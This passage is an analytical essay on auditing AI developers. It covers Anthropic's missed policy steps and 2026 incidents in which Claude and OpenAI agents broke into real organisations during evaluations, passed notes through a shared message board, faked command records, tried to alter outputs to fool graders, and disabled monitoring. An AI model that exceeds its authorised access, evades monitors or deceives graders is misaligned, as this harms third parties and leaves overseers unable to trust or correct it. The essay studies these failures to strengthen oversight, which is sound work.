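An auditor who gets only policies and internal reports can learn what the company intended to do and what staff wrote about it, but can rarely check whether those reports are true.

Technical access brings a security risk, because each additional person who can see code or model weights might leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with measures such as tiers of access, secure rooms for reading the most sensitive material, and time limits on access. They also see advantages in a mixed team, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists as needed. The permanent staff can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists supply expertise that the company could not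 easily keep in an audit department.

Audits could be annual, quarterly, continuous or prompted by an event. More frequent audits take more of the safety and development teams' time. But Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after three releases. A sensible compromise might be to check approvals at every release, which takes little time, and to examine monitoring and access controls once or twice a year.

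Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for an audit of approvals. The shortage of expertise is more serious. An auditor who cannot tell a thorough capability test from a superficial one might approve a set of test results because it has every required heading, much as the CIA lawyer may have done when reviewing the waterboarding tapes. Outside specialists would help, though many will have worked for the developers or hope to.

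Schuett also wrote that internal auditors have difficulty staying independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. The board cannot protect them well if the founder dominates it too. Hiring an outside firm does not remove the problem, as the experiment in Gujarat showed. Who selects the auditor and who can end the contract seem to matter more. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, but the policy does not require this for the firm that checks compliance.

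The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, asks for internal assurance but does not require an audit department. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A risk team that assesses its own processes might satisfy the wording, although it would lack the independence that makes internal audit useful. The Code is stricter about benchmarks. According to METR, companies have to define "measurable" levels of risk, which would help an auditor more than a word like "severe".

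### The steps Anthropic missed

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of requirements it had not fully met under the first version of its policy, from September 2023. It had found shortfalls in four areas when it reviewed its own compliance while preparing a new version.

Anthropic's policy required evaluations at least every three months, and the most recent set was three days late. Anthropic said staff had used the extra time to improve their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. Staff had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy, which on one reading required changing the policy first. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the policy's required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold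 increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and nothing in the list suggests otherwise. Some may have been authorised. Anthropic does not say who agreed to finish the evaluations late, or whether that person had the power to waive the deadline. Replacing the placeholder tests was a departure only under one interpretation of an ambiguous clause.

An internal auditor could probably have found at least two of the four without much technical knowledge. Dated records would have shown that the evaluations were late. The missing techniques were already in an internal report on the model's capabilities, so an auditor would only have had to compare that report with the policy. The safety margin would have been harder to check, because the auditor would have needed to understand what the tests could establish.

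In three of the four areas, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the interval for evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording on the placeholder tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. In the fourth area, the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff did, by tracking such gaps systematically. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed to be more flexible.

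There is a good argument for loosening rules in this way. Anthropic had found that a three-month interval led to rushed tests, and GovAI, writing about the later rewrite of the policy, thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. But it makes audit findings harder to use as a measure of whether compliance is improving. If a company loosens a rule each time it finds a breach, later audits will find fewer breaches even if nobody behaves differently. An auditor can guard against this by also reporting how much current conduct would have broken the previous version of the rule.

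The four areas are also a poor guide to how often Anthropic's staff depart from its rules, because the company decided what to look for, judged what it found, and chose what to publish. An outside auditor might find many more breaches, as the Justice Department's inspector general did at the FBI, or might find that the list was complete.

The table sets these shortfalls beside the channels through which a departure could come to light under Anthropic's present policy.

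| Channel | Who would learn of a departure | Areas in the October 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | Management; no duty to publish | 4, disclosed at most about 13 months after the missed step |
| Report by an employee | The board, in quarterly updates; the public only if Anthropic chooses | 0 |
| Annual outside review of compliance | Anthropic, which commissions it; no duty to publish | 0 |
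| Risk Report | The public, if Anthropic considers the deviation noteworthy | 0; Risk Reports did not yet exist |

The table lists only departures that became known, all at one company that chose to look for them and publish the results. A developer that never reviewed its own compliance would have no entries and would therefore appear more compliant. The other rows may show zeros because those channels found nothing, or because the company kept their findings internal.

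## Reviews of past AI agent activity at Anthropic and OpenAI

Every item on Anthropic's 2024 list was something its staff had done or failed to do. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began searching their stored records for cases where AI agents had departed from approved procedures. These searches are a fairly good test of after-the-fact audits because agents leave fuller records than employees do, and both companies have published the dates when their agents acted and when anyone noticed.

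### Anthropic's first review

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. On 23 July the company's staff began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. They soon found signs that Claude, Anthropic's model, may have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents.

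The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four affected the same company, and the other two affected one organisation each.

Claude's task in these runs was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, everything was a simulation without internet access, but this was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose evaluations these were. Claude mostly assumed the real systems it attacked were part of the exercise. Nobody had authorised an attack on a real organisation, so the attacks were departures from approved procedures whatever Claude believed. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

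The earliest incidents date from April, so they went undetected for about three months. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the second incident, Claude published malicious software on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after roughly an hour, though apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

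The transcripts existed all along, and some were easy to interpret. In all four runs against the first company, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. A search found all three incidents in about a day, so the three-month delay seems to have happened because nobody had looked. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it was prompted by a competitor's bad news.

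### Why a sample would probably have failed

If Anthropic had instead asked an auditor to read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, picked at random, the auditor would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six runs involved in the incidents. This figure comes from the sampling formula for detection and assumes the auditor would recognise such a run. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Even that sample would have had only about a 13% chance of including all three incidents, because two of them consisted of a single run each.

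An auditor who found one run could probably have found the others by looking into the internet connection they had in common. Starting with evaluations built by outside companies would also have worked better than sampling at random. But someone would first have had to suspect the problem, and until late July both Anthropic and Irregular believed that these environments were sealed.

### The incident from January

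According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic then searched much more widely, scanning about 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagging 9.2 million for closer review. The results, which it published in September, included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic discovered this incident in August, about seven months after it happened and after telling the public that the earliest incidents dated from April.

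The first review could have missed the January run either because the run was not among the 141,006 reviewed or because the reviewers misread it. The Next Web's account does not establish which happened, and the available evidence only weakly suggests that the run was outside the review's scope.

The wider scan covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first review, so it was far more likely to include a run that the first had left out. The January run also came from an evaluation by the same partner as the other three. By the end of July, Anthropic had good reason to read that partner's runs closely, so it is less likely that reviewers read the January run and found nothing wrong.

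But the first review was supposed to include every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the January run did reach it. If the run was out of scope, someone must have left out the earlier period or wrongly listed the evaluation as sealed. In the second case, the mistaken belief that caused the incidents would also have limited the search for them. The wider scan also used different tools, including methods for examining a model's internal workings, so it could have detected something that the first review had examined and cleared.

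Anyone with access could check in minutes whether the January run is on the list of 141,006. If it isn't, the scope was too narrow, and the wider scan has largely fixed the problem. If it is, reviewers misread the run, and Anthropic has reason to doubt its other clean results from July.

The overlap between the two searches gives little assurance that they found every incident. If the wider scan found the first three incidents again and added one, the method for estimating what two reviews both missed gives a total of four, which would leave none undiscovered. But that method assumes the searches were independent, and they were not. The same company ran the second search already knowing what the first three incidents looked like, so both searches could easily have missed an incident of a different kind.

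The longer investigation also seems to have changed Anthropic's diagnosis. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In the September assessment, as The Next Web describes it, Anthropic still blamed the misconfigured internet connection but also identified two faults in the models' reasoning: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The Next Web is harsher, arguing that developers have much less control than anyone had assumed over the environments where they switch off a model's safeguards.

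### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Anthropic had not looked at its records. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice a problem before the attack on Hugging Face and took some of them. The dates below come from two OpenAI publications of 26 August 2026, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The "message board" was shared internal software in which agents left each other notes, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

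| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
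| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared software | They took it offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert led staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way | The attack continued |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the evaluation that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next |

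Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. That was almost eight weeks after the team's observation in late May and a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that one of OpenAI's addresses had turned up in its own investigation.

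OpenAI's first announcement credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Attributing the attack required comparing records from two organisations. If Hugging Face had not noticed or reported the attack, OpenAI might have treated the alert as another internal security problem, as it had two weeks earlier.

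### Failing to see and failing to escalate

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which no court has yet tested, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own chronology includes both signs that it ignored and signs that it missed.

OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. It already had systems that scan a model's written reasoning and flag worrying behaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI reports that the current version of these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

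This is probably right, but it is an easy test. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring for the later investigation, and a system tuned to recognise a known case will usually do so. The result provides much less evidence about whether the monitoring would detect a future incident that looks different.

In late May and on 27 June, by contrast, people did notice unusual activity. The June responders traced it to agents using the message board. They may, understandably, have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to both episodes on the day the reports came out. Better monitoring would not have helped much at these points, since a tool had already raised an alert and staff had decided to let the evaluation continue.

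The response to the 5 July alert falls in between. Staff escalated it, found a serious compromise and repaired the software, but they treated it as an ordinary security problem. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing together. Someone who knew about the May observation might well have kept the evaluations off for longer.

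The FBI had a similar problem when its lawyers knew about exigent letters and the head of its counterterrorism division apparently did not. An after-the-fact audit is well suited to finding such failures because the warning is already in the organisation's files. An auditor who asked in June for every recent observation of agents using the internet without permission might have received the May report.

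It is less clear whether the decision on 27 June itself departed from procedure. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that it was making clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the earlier rules were vague on these points. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could check whether staff followed this rule by comparing the times of the alert and the pause.

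OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post published the same day says they "should have". At an event reported by Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of how the company had behaved. He also defended exposing models to real conditions, arguing that some risks appear only then. That argument supports testing models but does not explain why staff left an evaluation running after an alert.

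### OpenAI's search through its records

OpenAI began looking for other cases and found few at first. On 28 July it reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations.

By late September the search had grown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had notified "dozens" of outside parties and would notify more on a rolling basis. OpenAI was prioritising cases in which its models might have bypassed security or disrupted an online service. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts the number notified by 26 September at over 100.

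OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. According to TechSpot, the search used roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Reuters reported that OpenAI expected it to take months. At that rate, three months would cost at least $45 million. Few internal audit departments could spend that much on one question, though the cost is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

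A higher count of incidents became public on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News, adds that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. This is partly fair, given what Anthropic found, but it does not explain why OpenAI left most of the incidents undisclosed.

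These figures count different things, so they do not form a trend. One incident can affect several organisations, and one organisation can appear in several incidents. OpenAI sends a notice even when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so the count of notices may overstate the number of break-ins. The count will also rise as the search continues, even if the agents have stopped misbehaving. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the July attack as the most severe case the company had identified.

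In one of the more serious cases, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in June, but OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, according to TechSpot. The only confirmed unauthorised access was to that portal, and the agent accessed only public information on several other government websites.

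The two-month delay includes both the time OpenAI took to find the incident and the time it took to tell anyone, and the length of each can't be worked out from the total alone. The total is what matters to the authorities, who could not check their own systems until they knew. But an auditor would want the date on which someone at OpenAI first recognised the access. A date in September would mean the search was slow, while one in July would mean someone knew for weeks and said nothing. Both periods are known for the three incidents in Anthropic's first review. The company took about three months to find the earliest of them and three days to send the notices.

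### How a review of this size works

Someone first has to decide which runs and months to search. An error in that choice can prevent everyone who works on the later steps from finding a departure, as the January incident may show.

An automated search then goes through every record in scope and discards most of them. Anthropic's scan discarded about 98% of its transcripts. The remaining 9.2 million were too many for people to read, so AI models did most of the closer reading. Human investigators examine the cases the models flag. OpenAI's review is broadly similar: AI systems filter possible cases before people look at the evidence.

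Each step of the review can miss departures. If the search, the AI reader and the human investigator each catch 90% of the departures that reach them, the whole review finds about 73%. The 90% figure is invented, and the real rates could be much higher or lower.

False alarms make it hard to catch more real departures. If an AI reader wrongly passed on one in a thousand of 9.2 million transcripts, investigators would receive 9,200 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of one person's work. At an error rate of one in a hundred, it would take more than ten years. The company will therefore be tempted to make the AI reader stricter about what it passes on, which would cause it to miss more real departures.

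### Where AI reviewers go wrong

An AI reviewer does not get tired, and it applies the same standard to the last transcript as to the first. But copies of one model will tend to overlook the same types of departure, so a million of them are closer to a single reviewer than to a large team. Using a second model from another developer would probably reduce this risk, although two models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same departures.

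The transcript can also mislead the reviewer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model considered whether it was attacking the real internet, decided it was not, and then repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. A reviewer that trusts this reasoning might classify the run as a harmless exercise, especially if the reviewer is a model from the same family and finds the same argument convincing. A safer approach would be for the reviewer to check the model's account against network logs, which show where the traffic went.

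OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated, but it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. OpenAI also reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. Agents that have learned to deceive automated graders may also be able to deceive an AI reviewer, since it is more like a grader than a person.

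According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A search that starts from past alerts would miss whatever those agents did while the alerts were off. A search of the full transcripts might still find it, as long as the agents could not alter the transcripts too.

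### Missing logs and outside services

Even the full transcripts may omit some activity. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) lists the limits METR acknowledged in its examination of the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI: the volume of logs was very large, the records did not capture some of the activity, and METR used AI agents to help read the data. METR's findings therefore partly rely on AI-assisted review and are not a fully independent check on it.

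Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared software in early July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. Investigators could later reconstruct the messages, probably because responders had preserved the compromised version's storage before the rebuild.

The gap is wider when agents act on other people's websites. A transcript should record what an agent sent to a site, but the site's owner holds the record of what happened afterwards. In September, outside researchers reported that agents had left thousands of posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

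OpenAI may have seen this signal without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors were staff, the company's failure was in disclosing the posts rather than finding them. Other traces were in places where a company would be unlikely to look. Fortune (2026) also describes a university's public statistics page where agents had left their queries and one user's access key.

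OpenAI's notices can help here, because an organisation that receives one can search its own logs and report what it finds. Prompt notice also matters because many organisations delete routine logs after a few weeks or months. A website that an agent visited in June may have had no logs of the visit left by September.

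## How secrecy limits audits of AI developers

An organisation that receives one of OpenAI's notices can search its own logs, but nobody outside OpenAI can search the company's logs, its approval records, its internal messages or the instructions that staff gave the agents. An inspector general has a legal right to most of the equivalent records at a government agency, whereas an auditor at an AI developer sees only what the company agrees to show.

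### The auditor's powers

Two kinds of auditor might look for departures at a developer: internal auditors, who are employees reporting to the board, and outside assessors, who work under contract. Outside assessors get the most access in an embedded assessment, which gives them employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices.

| Power | Federal inspector general | Internal auditor at a developer | Embedded assessor |
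|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Legal right to the agency's records, though some agency heads can stop an audit | Whatever the board can secure from management | Whatever the contract covers |
| Interviews | Agency can order its staff to answer; few inspectors general can compel anyone else | Company can order its staff to answer | Staff whom the company makes available |
| Protection from dismissal | President must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | The board's support | The terms of the contract |
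| Publication | Report to Congress, which the agency head cannot rewrite | None without the company's consent | A public report if the contract allows one, usually with redactions |
| Body to report to | Congress | The board | The developer, and its board if the contract allows |

Inspectors general are less secure than the table suggests. FBI lawyers delayed the Justice Department inspector general's access for years to records that the law seemed to give him, and the notice rule did not protect the inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025. The larger difference is that an inspector general can take a serious finding to Congress.

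Outside assessors should find it easier than employees to report bad news, because they risk losing a contract rather than a job. But there are only a few large developers, and an assessor who upsets one may worry about losing work from the others. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. They want assessors to keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on the result. They would also let assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company's own governance has failed.

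### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because much of what makes one company's models better than another's is know-how that a visitor can absorb without copying a file. AI companies worry that evaluators will take this know-how to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One remedy is a cooling-off period, like the year that certain senior US bank examiners must wait before they accept paid work from a bank they have supervised. An assessor under a strict rule of this kind might pose less risk than an engineer who can go straight to a competitor.

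Security is another reason to limit auditors' access. Remote assessors need credentials, and anyone who stole them could in the worst case copy the model weights or insert a hidden flaw. A description of how a company contains its agents would also help anyone trying to get past the containment. But these are arguments about where the assessor should work. Charnock and colleagues think sensitive material is safer if the assessor reads it at the company's offices on a company device.

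The legal risk is harder to remove, and it is the most relevant to departures because proof that staff broke the company's rules is useful to anyone suing the company. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites assessors in may therefore create evidence against itself that a more secretive rival will never have. The contract can require the assessor to warn the developer of a court's demand and to ask for confidential treatment, but the court can still order disclosure. If the law required every developer to accept an audit, the most open company would at least no longer face the greatest legal risk.

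The need to protect confidential information justifies vetting assessors and controlling what information they take off site. It is a weaker justification for letting the company choose which employees they can interview. Staff do sometimes disclose information unrelated to the assessment, but a company that chooses the interviewees can also exclude those who know about a departure from approved procedures, and the assessor would have no way to tell.

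### METR and Redwood Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report describes no procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix. METR also removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission.

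METR then worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. They did two separate projects there in the summer, one on the Hugging Face attack and one on OpenAI's monitoring.

The investigation of the attack was planned as two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits, bringing the total to six days. The investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask how the datasets had come about, and when the first set of transcripts proved limited, they requested a fuller one.

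The investigators had only six days to review a large amount of material, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine is a hostile source, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators were just as frank about the agents' poor judgement in their own report.

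The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some runs had ended early or their computing environments had reset. Techniques for faking the record of an agent's commands affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, so those transcripts did not match what the agents had done. OpenAI had reported that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the agents supplied false entries without altering the logging system, but an auditor who trusted the transcripts would be misled either way.

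The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report (METR, 2026). The two sides agreed on wording to describe the redactions. At the top of the report, the investigators state whether they think OpenAI removed anything important. This helps readers judge how far to trust a report they cannot see in full.

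The second piece of work had weaker terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to assess OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times reports that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future.

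The assessments at both companies found weaknesses that could have let agents' actions escape monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. In the toxin laboratory, by contrast, the auditors returned to check that the director had carried out their recommendations.

### The November agreements

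In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI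 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer, but an assessor that works mainly for the company's own researchers provides little outside scrutiny.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. Apollo can see relevant code, training data and results, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

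*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to go ahead under that rule. Goldring, by contrast, invited all MI5 staff to contact his team directly.

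Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's monitoring assessment, where the researchers could not reveal the redactions on their own.

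The interview terms are more troubling. Apollo, quoted by thezvi, says it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Under this rule, the auditors at the toxin laboratory could have published the badge data, which they had obtained without relying on anyone's word. They could have published the technicians' statement that their supervisor told them to sign for each other only if the laboratory confirmed it or other evidence supported it. The public would have learned that technicians entered alone, but perhaps not why. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but a company's confirmation is not a very good test of truth, as the MI5 case showed.

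Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments do not yet have established standards, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale also think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo may have barely started the work, but it should be possible to check this prediction because Apollo has the right to explain its limits.

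Anthropic's commitment is broader on paper, though Altman's promise also sounded broader than the agreements that followed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He has since written that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact material that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but again could not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal at a company that sells AI models, so the extent of redaction depends heavily on who defines the phrase.

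### How inside access helps to find past departures

Most of this work tests current safeguards. An assessor tries to get an agent's actions past a monitor, or looks for signs that training has rewarded deception. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was retrospective, but it examined what agents had done. According to the companies' and assessors' descriptions, none of these engagements set out to check whether staff had obtained the required approvals.

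Tests of current safeguards can still help an auditor review past activity. If a monitor misses some kinds of activity, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence that no such activity occurred. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, so their findings also bear on how much weight to give a lack of alerts in the preceding weeks. An auditor could use the findings to decide which old records to search again.

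Employee-like access could also let assessors see records that would show when staff departed from approved procedures. Charnock and colleagues list decisions to deploy a model, changes to agents' permissions, incident logs and board minutes among the documents that assessors might review. An assessor could compare the date a team began using a model with the date someone approved it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests could not catch a skipped approval either, because it leaves no trace in the model.

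For detecting unauthorised departures from procedure, the most serious omission from OpenAI's agreements is probably access to internal messages. E-mails helped to show who knew what in the FBI's exigent letters case. At OpenAI, an assessor who could read staff messages might have found the late-May warning that the leaders who handled the attack had missed. The omission matters less for Apollo's four claims, which mostly concern the models.

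Reading everyone's messages would also expose personal matters and business plans. A reasonable compromise might be to let assessors choose the search terms and dates while a company lawyer removes private material and logs each removal. The lawyer could still remove too much, as the FBI's auditors feared, but assessors could use the log to challenge specific removals.

Charnock and colleagues prefer permanent assessors because internal systems change too quickly for occasional visitors to keep up. A permanent assessor can check whether the company kept its promises and already knows where the records are when something goes wrong. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant for similar reasons, though its managers estimate that inspectors still see only a small part of what happens there.

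Long stays also make assessors friendlier with the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings. This would probably help most against the kind of misplaced trust that misled MI5's internal investigators.

Another option is unannounced visits, which would make it harder for staff to tidy up beforehand. These are awkward to arrange at an AI developer because a newcomer needs vetting, a company device and someone to explain the systems. A resident assessor could make unannounced checks more easily, for example by asking for the previous Tuesday's approval records without warning.

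### Employees as sources

Assessors who can't read internal messages depend on employees to tell them what is missing, and employees have reason to hesitate. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over sharing confidential information. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives its training methods to a rival. But colleagues may know only that people lost their jobs after sharing something, and may conclude that it is safest to share nothing.

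In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said in an interview that he had sent outside researchers a planning document on safety and security for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier received a warning for sending board members a memo about the company's poor security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. An outsider would need the document, the memo and the company's internal discussion of both to know whom to believe.

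California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and who report concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

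This protection covers only some departures from approved procedures. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of one to the attorney general should be protected. Breaking an unpublished internal rule does not in itself breach the Act, so an employee who reports it would have to show a catastrophic danger or rely on some other law. The Act also does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected reports. The employee best placed to help Apollo may therefore have less protection when speaking to it than when speaking to the attorney general.

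### California's lawsuit

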